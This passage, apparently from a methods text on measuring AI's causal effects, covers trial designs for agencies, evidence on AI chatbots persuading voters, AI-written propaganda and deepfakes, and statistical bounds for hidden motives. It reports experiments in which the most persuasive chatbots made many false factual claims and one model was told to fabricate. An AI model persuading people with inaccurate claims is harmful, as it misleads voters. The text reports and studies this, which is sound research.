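The most strongly motivated adopters are the least likely to take part in experiments. A ministry that wants to jail its critics will not let a researcher randomly withhold its cameras. Companies may refuse for commercial reasons. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it relied on evidence the company showed it rather than an experiment. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

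### Designs that a public agency could use

Public agencies can often randomise easily, because they rarely have the money or staff to install a system everywhere at once. If 60 disability offices apply for a pilot that has room for 30, a lottery is a fair way to choose and creates a comparison group. Before the draw, the agency should ask each manager about plans for staffing and appeals. Afterwards, it should keep collecting data from the offices that lose.

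Suppose the outcome is the number of days an office takes to apply a changed rule correctly, and this varies between offices with a standard deviation of 20 days. With 30 offices in each group, the standard error of the difference is

20 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 5.2 days.

The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 14 days. Testing whether the effect differs between eager and reluctant offices is much harder. If half the offices are eager, the standard error of that difference is 10.3 days, twice that of the overall effect, so the agency would need four times as many offices to estimate it as precisely. Several states might have to run the trial together to get enough offices.

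If the agency has already decided to equip every office, it can randomise the order. It might sign one contract for three waves of 20 offices, six months apart. Offices in the last wave would go without the system for the first year and serve as a comparison group. The agency should tell each office its date as late as training allows, since a manager who knows the software is coming may stop replacing people who leave. It should also record which version of the model each wave receives, because the third wave may get a better one.

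A trial is possible even when a tool is launched statewide. Utah planned to introduce the PSA in every county in the same summer, but it arranged to withhold the tool from a random share of cases in some counties (Access to Justice Lab, 2018). Salt Lake County had used another risk assessment for five years, so the plan there was to give judges the PSA and, in a random share of cases, answers from a pretrial interview as well. An agency whose staff refuse to give up AI could similarly randomise an upgrade, a warning label or a second human review.

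Agencies can also measure motive. *Study Designs to Assess Real-World Interventions to Prevent COVID-19* notes that a two-stage preference trial can randomise whole sites instead of individuals. Some offices could therefore choose whether to adopt AI, while a lottery decided for the others. In a selective trial, managers could bid staff training days instead of money, which would reduce the advantage of offices with large budgets.

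A legislature that pays for local police technology could require forces to accept a random place in the queue as a condition of the grant. This could bring in forces that would not volunteer for the experiment. Forces with their own money could still buy the technology early, so the researchers would also need data on those purchases.

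## Elections: what campaigns and propagandists gain from AI

Anyone who says that AI changed an election is making several claims. A campaign or propagandist adopted AI and so produced more content, or different content. Voters saw it, and enough of them changed their minds, or changed whether they voted, to alter the result. Most studies test only one of these claims.

| Link | Usual evidence | What it leaves open |
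|---|---|---|
| A campaign adopts AI | Counts of AI-made ads, leaked prompts | What the campaign would have made without AI |
| Its output changes | One outlet before and after adoption | Whether anyone read the extra output |
| Voters see the output | Platform records, which outsiders rarely get | Whether the viewers already agreed |
| Voters change their minds or turnout | Experiments that assign people to read or chat | How many people would do so unpaid |
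| The result changes | Votes in places with more and less AI content | Why some places had more |

The links multiply, so one weak link can make the whole effect small. For a campaign chatbot that argues with the other side's supporters,

votes gained on the opponent = 2 × opponent's voters × share who chat × share of those who switch × share of switches that last until polling day.

The 2 is there because a voter who switches sides takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, which changes the gap between them by two. Someone persuaded only to stay home changes it by one.

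Suppose a candidate trails by 20,000 votes in a state where 2 million people vote, about 1 million of them for the opponent. If 2% of the opponent's voters talk to the candidate's chatbot, one in 25 of those switches, and a third of the switches last, the gap shrinks by 2 × 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.04 × ⅓, or about 533 votes. That is under 3% of the gap. Closing it would require three-quarters of the opponent's voters to talk to the chatbot. But in a contest decided by 500 votes, the same chatbot would change the winner. The persuasion figures are close to what an American experiment found, but the 2% is a guess.

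The figure of 533 votes also compares the chatbot with doing nothing. If the campaign would otherwise have spent the money on volunteers who would have won 300 votes, AI added 233. A rival with its own chatbot might win those back.

### How persuasive chatbots are

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Conversation moved opinion more than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. About two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained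 a month later.

The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training were also less accurate, with about 30% of their factual claims wrong. But the inaccurate claims do not seem to have made them more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive.

In a December 2025 *Nature* study, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates rather than issues. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020. In experiments with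 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

The 3.9-point shift is a change in how people rated a candidate, not in vote share. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. David Rand, a senior member of the research team, told AFP that about one in 25 Americans and about one in ten Canadians and Poles switched when asked how they would vote that day (The Star's *Studies*, 2025). A third of the effect on Americans' attitudes lasted a month. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who wrote a commentary on the research, says the chatbots make people like the opposing candidate more without changing their view of their own candidate (Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). That would explain why so few Americans changed their vote in such a polarised contest.

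The best evidence on what a campaign gains by using AI in place of people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. Professional canvassers, most of whom had held thousands of such conversations, moved opinions by 6.9 points. AI moved them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. It also beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped to choose the issues and had prepared for hours. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached. The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims in each conversation.

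Compared with no conversation, AI had a persuasive effect of 12.9 points and human persuaders 7.3. A campaign that would otherwise have paid canvassers to hold the same conversations therefore gains about 6 points of persuasion from AI, not 13. Five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded, so conversations in January may have little influence on a vote in November. AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points (range 0.4 to 3.3) and the human persuaders' to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

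AI can also change what people do. Compared with a control group, participants who talked to AI gave an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who talked to canvassers gave 7 pence more. But giving away part of a bonus is easier than going out to vote for a candidate one used to oppose. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision four and a half months later.

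### Why forced exposure does not measure deployment

All these experiments pay people to hold the conversation. This *forced exposure* is a good way to measure persuasion, but it reaches everyone in the experiment, whereas a campaign has to find voters who will talk to its bot without being paid.

Suppose a campaign texts a chatbot link to 100,000 voters, half of them supporters and half opponents. If 4% of the supporters and 1% of the opponents open the chat, the bot talks to 2,000 supporters and 500 opponents. If it persuades one in 25 of those opponents, it wins over 20 voters. If all 50,000 opponents had chatted, it would have won over 2,000 at the same rate. An experiment can estimate the one-in-25 rate, but the total also depends on how many opponents open the chat. Even the rate may be wrong for the 500, since people who choose to open an opponent's chatbot may be unusually open-minded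 or may only want to argue.

Real campaigns also answer each other, but nobody in these experiments heard from the other side's bot straight afterwards. Participants in the candidate experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives this as one reason to doubt that the effects would carry over to real politics. It is unclear whether knowing this made them easier or harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to weaken them. They also note that pieces of online content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. If so, the number of people who see a message matters most, and the experiments hold that number fixed.

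Forced exposure could also make AI look less important than it is, because many voters now consult chatbots voluntarily, perhaps many times in a campaign. In a survey by political consultants, one voter in five planned to use AI to research a race, and twice as many had already received election details in an AI search summary (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). If those summaries favoured one party, they would reach more people than any campaign's bot. But no campaign would have adopted anything, so the question would be about the companies that make the search tools. A two-line summary is also much less exposure than nine minutes of argument.

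### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

Researchers can't enrol deceptive campaigns in experiments. DC Weekly, a fake American news site run by a Russian influence operation, is useful to study because they know almost to the day when it began using a language model. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected nearly 23,000 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site mostly copied stories from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT, changing little more than the name of the source. After that date, it used AI to rewrite the stories. One article carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

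The operators were plainly motivated adopters. Fragments of their prompts, left in the articles by mistake, show that they asked for a cynical tone about the American government and a slant towards Republicans. The sources they copied before they had AI suggest they already wanted much the same thing.

After adopting AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had slumped in the two months before adoption, so Wack and colleagues sensibly used the busier period before the slump as the baseline. The average entropy of its articles, a measure of how varied each article's topics are, also rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is only limited evidence that the site covered more topics, because a typical article could mix more topics while the site's overall range stayed the same.

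To test persuasiveness, the team showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn at random from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Both sets persuaded readers. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but chance could explain the difference, and readers found the site equally credible either way. The test covered one topic and twenty articles, so it could have missed a modest gain or loss in persuasiveness.

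It is unclear how much of the extra output was due to AI. The study has no comparison site, and it acknowledges that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time. Copying and pasting an article takes very little work, so writing may not have been what limited the site's output. The operators may have decided to expand, found more money and bought AI as part of the same plan. However, leaked prompts show that the AI also scored stories for importance, which probably made choosing them quicker.

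The site's sources also changed, from The Gateway Pundit and RT to Fox News and a wider range of Russian state media. The new sources are a mediator if the operators could use them only because AI could translate them or add the slant the operators wanted, and a confounder if the operators had meant to switch anyway. World events are a clearer confounder. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, less than three weeks after the adoption, and the site wrote more about guns and crime afterwards. That increase remained when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. Sister sites that still copied by hand would have been a useful comparison group, since they would have faced the same news and perhaps been paid by the same people.

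Publishing more articles does not necessarily bring more readers, and the study did not measure readership. Most of the rewritten stories were probably there to make the site look genuine, so that readers would believe a few invented ones. One of these, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress. The operators cared about how far such stories spread, and nobody knows whether the yacht story would have spread less from a site full of copied articles.

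Propagandists could produce content on this scale before AI, but they had to pay many people to do it. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used a team of 400 to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The items reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, and researchers still argue about whether they had any effect. AI has cut the wage bill for this kind of work, but that does not mean the work wins votes.

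### Fakes that needed no AI

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the most direct attempt to work out what political fakery would have looked like without AI. Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. In 39 of the 78 cases, there was no intent to deceive. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a cloned one. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content with actors, impersonators or photo editors would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

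A fake call in President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. The magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A voice impersonator could have done it for more money, and the consultant behind the call was willing to risk what became a $6 million fine, so for him AI was a cheaper way to do what he already intended. The same may not be true of others. Someone who could have paid an impersonator $300 would not necessarily have done so, especially as the impersonator would be a witness. A prankster with no budget might not have made a fake at all without AI.

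Kapoor and Narayanan also cite counts showing that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in the 2024 US campaign. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. These counts rely on fact-checkers noticing the fakes, and a good deepfake is harder to notice than a bad edit, but the bias would have to be very large to reverse the ratio. AI also did not drive the two big false stories of the last weeks of the US campaign, about migrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

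Their explanation is that demand matters more than supply. People accept falsehoods that suit their existing views, so crude fakes are enough to persuade partisans, and making them more polished still doesn't persuade other people. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), an interview study in Taiwan and India separate from the DC Weekly research, puts more emphasis on the risks to people who make propaganda. Influencers and political consultants there often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, to limit their legal and reputational risks.

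### Slovakia and Romania

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, an audio recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with a journalist about rigging the vote. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. The country's pre-election media silence made the recording hard to rebut. Šimečka's party then lost to Robert Fico's Smer, 18% to 23%, and many commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake.

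Fico's party beat Šimečka's by about 148,000 votes. To have decided which party came first, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 people, or one voter in 40, from Šimečka to Fico within two days, or keep 148,000 of Šimečka's supporters at home. Neither is impossible, but no published count shows how many voters heard the recording and believed it. Comparing the result with the last polls doesn't help much, because polls are often wrong by several points and other events in the last days of a campaign can also change votes. Coming first also did not settle who governed, because Fico needed two coalition partners.

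Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024 with 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, after the government declassified intelligence reports about coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers. The ruling mentioned AI, along with other digital technology and undeclared funding. The court was judging whether the contest had been fair, and it did not estimate how many votes any of these factors had changed.

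Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, so he would have had to lose roughly one in six of his votes to miss the run-off. Coordinated accounts and paid influencers may have had that much effect. But neither requires generative AI, since an operation with the same money and accounts could have posted videos made by hand. If "AI" includes the system TikTok uses to choose what each user sees, then AI was probably essential to his rise, but TikTok had adopted that system years earlier for other reasons.

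### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns have since taken up AI on a large scale. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, backed by at least $80 million in spending, most of it pro-Republican (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). In October it counted 220 ads and $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the total after the election was $187 million and that Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads.

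These figures show little beyond adoption, the first link. The money paid mainly for showing the ads, and the campaigns would presumably have spent most of it on other ads if AI had not existed. The totals also include all the spending on an ad even if AI enhanced only one scene. The October figures average over $600,000 per ad, so even if AI saved tens of thousands of dollars on making each one, the saving was small compared with the cost of showing it. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that distribution is the bottleneck.

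Comparing candidates who had AI ads with those who did not would not show how the ads affected votes. Groups spend most where races are close, and Republicans made nearly all the ads, so any difference in votes could also reflect the closeness of the race or whatever else helped or hurt Republicans that year. It would be better to compare AI-made and conventional attack ads from the same group in the same race.

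Foreign operations also used AI. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Legitimate outlets published some of the stories, which is evidence of reach as well as output, but doesn't show whether they affected votes. If foreign propaganda has grown since 2024, AI may not be the only cause, because by August 2025 the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that worked with companies to counter it (Axios, 2025, *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*).

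### Scale, personalisation and trust

People who worry about AI in elections can accept that single fakes rarely matter and still expect harm from many small messages. *Copypasta* campaigns post one message over and over, because people are more inclined to believe what they have heard before. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers what happens when AI rewords the message each time so it no longer looks copied. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates do not resolve this concern, because a few hundred dollars per fake is a small expense for one but adds up to millions for 10,000. Their point about demand does apply, since the 10,000 versions compete for the same people's attention.

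The evidence for personalisation is weaker than its reputation suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's stated opinions and, in some versions, their age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (range 0.22 to 0.64). Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A campaign might gain more from using AI to choose whom to contact than from tailoring its arguments, but neither study tested this.

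Trust is the hardest of the three to study. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' fear that voters will start to doubt what is real. Politicians can exploit that doubt by dismissing genuine recordings as fakes. Labels are a limited remedy, since over 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). If trust falls everywhere, including in races with no deepfakes, a comparison between races will miss the harm. News stories about deepfakes may also spread more distrust than the deepfakes do. An experiment could show some people such stories, then show everyone a genuine video and ask whether it is real. That would measure the effect of the stories, which would remain even if any one campaign gave up AI.

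### Designs that could identify an effect

A platform could run a *holdout*, in which it hides AI-made political ads from a random share of users and compares their turnout with everyone else's. To measure what AI adds, the platform would need to show those users a conventional ad from the same campaign instead. Replacing the AI-made ad with an unrelated one, such as an ad for shoes, would measure the effect of the political ad as a whole. With turnout near 50%, each group would need about 4 million people for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points, though using records of past voting would reduce that number. Users in the holdout may still hear about the ads from friends, so it would be better to randomise whole towns, although this would make the estimate less precise.

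The platform must also be able to recognise AI content, and the study itself would interfere with an election. If one party makes 90% of the ads, hiding them from equal shares of each party's audience is not neutral. An outside body should at least approve the plan beforehand and publish the results, since a company that profits from political ads has reasons to prefer some findings.

Campaigns could randomise their own use of AI more easily. A campaign might randomly divide 300 precincts into three groups and send voters an invitation to chat with an AI, an invitation to chat with a volunteer, or nothing. The analysis should compare everyone in each group, including those who ignored the invitation, so that the result reflects low take-up as it would occur in real life. Researchers could measure votes as well as turnout because precinct totals are public, even though individual ballots are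 secret. In the earlier example, where 2% of opponents chat and one in 75 of those makes a lasting switch, the bot would persuade about 27 of every 100,000 opponents. A trial of this size could not distinguish that effect from zero, but it could rule out the effects of several percentage points that people fear.

Trials of political bots cannot cover the deceptive campaigns that cause most concern, because no ethics board should approve a trial in which the bots lie to participants. Lin and colleagues limited the harm by randomly assigning bots to both sides and telling participants afterwards what had happened. A campaign that wants to win will do neither, and it may publish only the trials that make its methods look good.

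Researchers can use changes in rules to study less cooperative adopters. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) points out that American states have a patchwork of laws on disclosing AI in political ads, and a researcher could compare states that adopt a law in different years. But legislatures may pass these laws because of a scandal, and television signals and social media posts cross state lines. A study with one election result every two years also has very few periods in which to check for parallel trends, so weekly surveys of what voters believe would be a more useful outcome than seats won.

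AI companies change their rules more often and with less warning. Late in the 2024 campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many election questions, while Perplexity did not. Researchers with access to a panel of users could have compared how knowledge and voting intentions changed over those weeks among users of the restricted chatbots and users of Perplexity. Some people would have switched to Perplexity to get answers, so the panel would have to record which products each person used before the change. Bans on propagandists' accounts are harder to study this way. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly, its operators soon had several similar sites running, so a study that followed only the original site would have counted the exposure as a success.

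## Bounding the effect when motive cannot be observed

Some adopters will never enter a trial, and many leave no record of what they wanted before they had AI. Researchers who cannot remove the influence of motive can still calculate how large AI's effect could be and how strong a hidden motive would have to be to explain the whole result.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose 40 of 100 cities buy facial recognition. Over the next year, 60% of the buyers detain a protest organiser, compared with 20% of the other cities. Nobody knows what share of the buyers would have done so without the software, but it must lie between 0% and 100%. The effect on the buyers therefore lies between 60 − 100 = −40 and 60 − 0 = +60 percentage points. The economist Charles Manski introduced these *worst-case bounds* to causal inference in 1990. They require no assumption about why the cities bought the software.

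Bounds on the average effect across all 100 cities must also allow for what the software would do in the 60 cities that lack it. If every city had it, between 24% and 84% would detain an organiser. If none had it, between 12% and 52% would. The average effect is then between −28 and +72 percentage points. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) shows that such bounds always include zero, however many cities the researcher studies. Concluding that AI raised or lowered the harm therefore requires an assumption beyond the data.

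Two modest assumptions narrow the range for adopters a good deal.

| Assumption | Effect on adopters, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −40 to +60 |
| Buyers were at least as inclined to detain organisers as other cities | −40 to +40 |
| The software never prevents a detention | 0 to +60 |
| Both | 0 to +40 |

If buyers were already at least as inclined as non-buyers to detain organisers, at least 20% of them would have done so without the software, so the raw gap of 40 points is the most that AI can have added. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, call this assumption monotone treatment selection, and call the assumption that the software does not reduce detentions monotone treatment response. Either can be wrong. Cameras might reduce detentions by frightening organisers into staying at home. In studies of jobs, adopters are often growing firms that were less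 inclined than others to dismiss people, and the raw gap is then the least that AI can have added.

A researcher's assumption about motive can decide the conclusion. Manski and Nagin (1998), in *Bounding Disagreements About Treatment Effects*, studied whether young offenders in Utah reoffended after judges sent them to residential treatment. They calculated one set of bounds assuming that judges chose whatever would minimise reoffending, and another assuming that judges sent the riskiest offenders to residential treatment. The conclusions about the treatment varied with the assumption.

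Bounds can also include the always-takers, whom an instrument leaves out. In the earlier subsidy example, 20% of firms would buy AI without the subsidy and 15% bought it because of the subsidy. Suppose AI makes firms in the 15% group 10 percentage points more likely to dismiss someone, and that 70% of always-takers dismiss someone. AI's effect on always-takers is between −30 and +70 points, so its average effect on all adopters in the subsidised districts is between −13 and +44. That range is 57 points wide, compared with 100 for the worst-case range. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that researchers who report only the effect on compliers give up relevance for certainty. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) recommends reporting both, since wide bounds alone can obscure a clear effect on compliers.

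### How strong would a hidden plan have to be?

Worst-case bounds allow for any motive, however absurdly strong. A critic usually has something more specific in mind, such as a plan to cut staff that predates AI. The bias from such a plan is

bias = (share of adopters with a plan − share of non-adopters with a plan) × effect of a plan on the outcome.

Among the thousand firms, 50% of adopters and 5.9% of non-adopters had a plan, and a plan cut staff by 10 points. Multiplying the difference in shares by the plan's effect gives a bias of 0.441 × −10 = −4.4 points, and subtracting this from the raw gap of −5.4 leaves the true effect of −1. The formula assumes that a plan has the same effect at adopters and non-adopters, and that the two groups do not differ in other ways that affect staffing.

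Someone who cannot see adopters' plans can try different assumptions about them. The table gives the remaining effect of AI, in percentage points, after removing the resulting bias from the raw figure of −5.4.

| How much more common plans are among adopters | A plan cuts 10 points | 15 points | 20 points | 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 points | −3.6 | −2.7 | −1.8 | **0** |
| 27 points | −2.7 | −1.4 | **0** | +2.7 |
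| 36 points | −1.8 | **0** | +1.8 | +5.4 |
| 54 points | **0** | +2.7 | +5.4 | +10.8 |

The table quantifies the objection that adopters would have cut staff anyway. If existing plans typically cut a tenth of the staff, more than half of the adopters must have had such a plan for AI to have had no effect. The table replaces an exact assumption with a range of possible departures from it, as Rambachan and Roth's bounds do for event studies.

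Real estimates can be much more fragile than this one. In Rice and Guerrini's paired comparison, AI lowered yearly employment growth by an estimated 1.1 percentage points. If restructuring plans lowered yearly growth by 5 points, they would account for the entire estimate if they were 22 percentage points more common among adopters than among the firms paired with them.

### Oster's coefficient-stability method

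Researchers often add controls to a regression and, if the estimate barely moves, conclude that hidden factors matter little. Oster (2016) explains why that can mislead in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*. Suppose able people study longer and also earn more, and a researcher can measure only a minor component of ability. Controlling for that component hardly changes the estimated return to education, but only because it explains little about wages, and the bias from the rest of ability remains.

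Her remedy is to scale the movement in the estimate by the change in R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the regression explains. In its simplest form,

adjusted estimate = controlled estimate + (controlled − uncontrolled estimate) × (maximum R² − controlled R²) ÷ (controlled R² − uncontrolled R²).

Suppose that controlling for size and sector moves AI's estimated effect from −5.4 to −4.4 and raises R² from 0.10 to 0.30. If the hidden factors could raise R² to 0.39, the adjusted estimate is about −4. If they could raise R² to 1, the adjusted estimate is −0.9.

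Nobody observes the maximum R², so the answer depends heavily on a guess. Oster suggests 1.3 times the controlled R², a standard that at least 90% of the randomised results she examined would survive. Those results don't show how much of a firm's job cuts its board's plan would explain. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how people's votes on chatbot answers changed over time, the 1.3 rule gives a maximum R² of 0.026. Selection on hidden factors would then have to be 35.9 times selection on the recorded ones to eliminate the trend. With an assumed maximum of 0.1, the figure falls to 2.7.

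Economists call that ratio δ, and usually treat a result as robust if only a δ above 1 would reduce the effect to zero. The simple formula sets δ to 1, and the method assumes that the hidden factors are uncorrelated with the recorded ones. Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, describe a flaw in δ that matters a great deal when the hidden factor is motive. δ divides the hidden factor's relative importance for adoption by its relative importance for the outcome. If a secret plan is ten times as strongly related to adoption as the recorded controls are, and ten times as strongly related to job cuts, δ is 10 ÷ 10 = 1, which researchers would read as "equal selection".

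Masten and Poirier also prove that a δ of 1 or less is always enough to make the data consistent with an effect of the opposite sign, because the possible bias becomes unlimited as δ approaches 1 and the estimate can jump past zero. Their main example is a study that found more people joined the Nazi party in German towns with more clubs and associations. Reducing that effect to exactly zero takes a δ of −32, but reversing it takes only 0.586. They advise researchers to state the largest bias they consider plausible. If the bias is at most twice the estimate, reversing the sign takes a δ of 2.83 under the 1.3 rule, but only 0.68 if the maximum R² is 1.

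### Rosenbaum bounds and E-values

*Rosenbaum bounds* apply to matched pairs of firms. The researcher supposes that a hidden factor could make one firm's odds of adopting AI up to Γ times those of its match, then finds how large Γ must be before the result could be due to chance.

Suppose exactly one firm dismissed people in each of 100 pairs, and it was the adopter in 65 of them. If both firms in each pair were equally likely to adopt, the adopter would be the one dismissing people in 65 or more pairs about 0.2% of the time. In the worst case, a firm with a hidden plan always does the dismissing, and it is the adopter with probability Γ ÷ (1 + Γ). At Γ = 1.5 that probability is 60%, and 65 or more such pairs would occur about 18% of the time. The chance of 65 or more passes 5% at a Γ of about 1.3. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) reports a similar limit of 1.34 for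 its finding that Chilean pupils who repeated a grade were less likely to repeat another.

A Γ of 1.3 is small compared with the effect of a plan among the thousand firms. Those with a plan adopted at odds of 160 to 40 and those without at odds of 160 to 640, so the plan multiplied the odds by 16. A study that survives a Γ of 2 may look solid and still offer little protection against a motive like that. But *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) points out that Γ limits the largest hidden bias in *any* pair, so a few extreme cases can also make a sound result look fragile. Its method limits the bias in most pairs and leaves the rest unlimited, which suits a sample in which a handful of firms had already decided on layoffs.

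The *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced, needs only a risk ratio (RR), the harm's frequency among adopters divided by its frequency among non-adopters:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If adopters are twice as likely as non-adopters to dismiss people, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. This means that a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both adoption and dismissals by risk ratios of about 3.4 each, beyond what the controls capture. If its link with one were weaker, its link with the other would have to be stronger.

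The thousand firms show why that last condition matters. Among them, 50% of adopters and 5.9% of non-adopters cut at least a tenth of their staff. The risk ratio is 8.5 and the E-value is 16.5, even though AI did not cause any firm to cross that threshold. Every firm that crossed it had already planned to. Plans were only 8.5 times as common among adopters, but because they completely determined the outcome, they account for the entire risk ratio.

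Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) found that few papers using E-values conclude that confounding threatens their results. They warned that because E-values are so easy to calculate, researchers may use them instead of thinking about what the confounders are. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming the likely confounders, comparing the E-value with known associations, and calculating it for the confidence interval as well as the estimate.

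### Recorded controls are a poor guide to motive

*Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) makes the general point that benchmarks from recorded variables do not limit how strong the real confounder could be unless the researcher adds a strong assumption that the two are alike. This matters here because all these methods make it tempting to write that a hidden factor "would have to be three times as important as firm size". *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison only where the hidden factor's influence does not exceed the measured one's. There is no reason to expect that of motive, because size and sector make job cuts somewhat more likely, while a board's decision to dismiss a tenth of the staff is nearly the same thing as the job cut.

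A better benchmark is motive, measured wherever documents survive. If coders can find restructuring plans that predate AI at 100 listed firms, researchers can estimate how much more common those plans were among adopters and how deep the cuts that followed were. They can then use those figures in the bias formula for firms without documents, though private firms may plan differently.

### Outcomes that AI could not affect

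A *negative control outcome* is one that the motive would change but AI could not. Suppose police in cities with facial recognition detain 30% more protesters than police elsewhere. In the same cities, a clerk decides from a paper form whether to permit a march. Facial recognition should not affect the share of applications the clerk refuses, but a mayor who wants fewer protests would. If that share also rose after the city bought facial recognition, the mayor's wishes probably explain some of the extra detentions.

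Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set two conditions for a negative control outcome: the treatment must not cause it, and the hidden factors that affect it must be the same ones that affect the main outcome. They advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will count as a null result, because an imprecise estimate near zero does not rule out confounding. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, argue that nobody can prove the association is zero, and that these tests can both miss confounding and raise false alarms. The permit test would miss the motive of a mayor who works only through the police, because permit refusals would not change. It might raise a false alarm if the city started keeping better records when it installed the cameras, because refusals could then appear to rise. *Detection bias and the role of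 negative control outcomes* warns that when several biases are present, it is hard to tell them apart with such a test.

With many negative controls, a researcher can estimate how far off the method tends to be. For example, the same event study run on 40 purchases that cannot replace staff, such as office furniture, might find an average "effect" on employment of −2%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An AI estimate of −4% with a standard error of 0.5 points would be eight standard errors from zero, but only 1.3 standard deviations from the average false effect. This calibration assumes that the bias for AI resembles the bias for furniture, which may not hold because managers rarely buy furniture in order to dismiss people.

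### Combining studies with different biases

*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) recommends combining approaches whose main biases are unrelated. Agreement between them is most convincing when those biases would push the results in opposite directions. If a study of firms in trouble and a study of newly funded start-ups both found that AI reduced hiring, selection could hardly explain the second finding, because newly funded start-ups usually plan to hire more.

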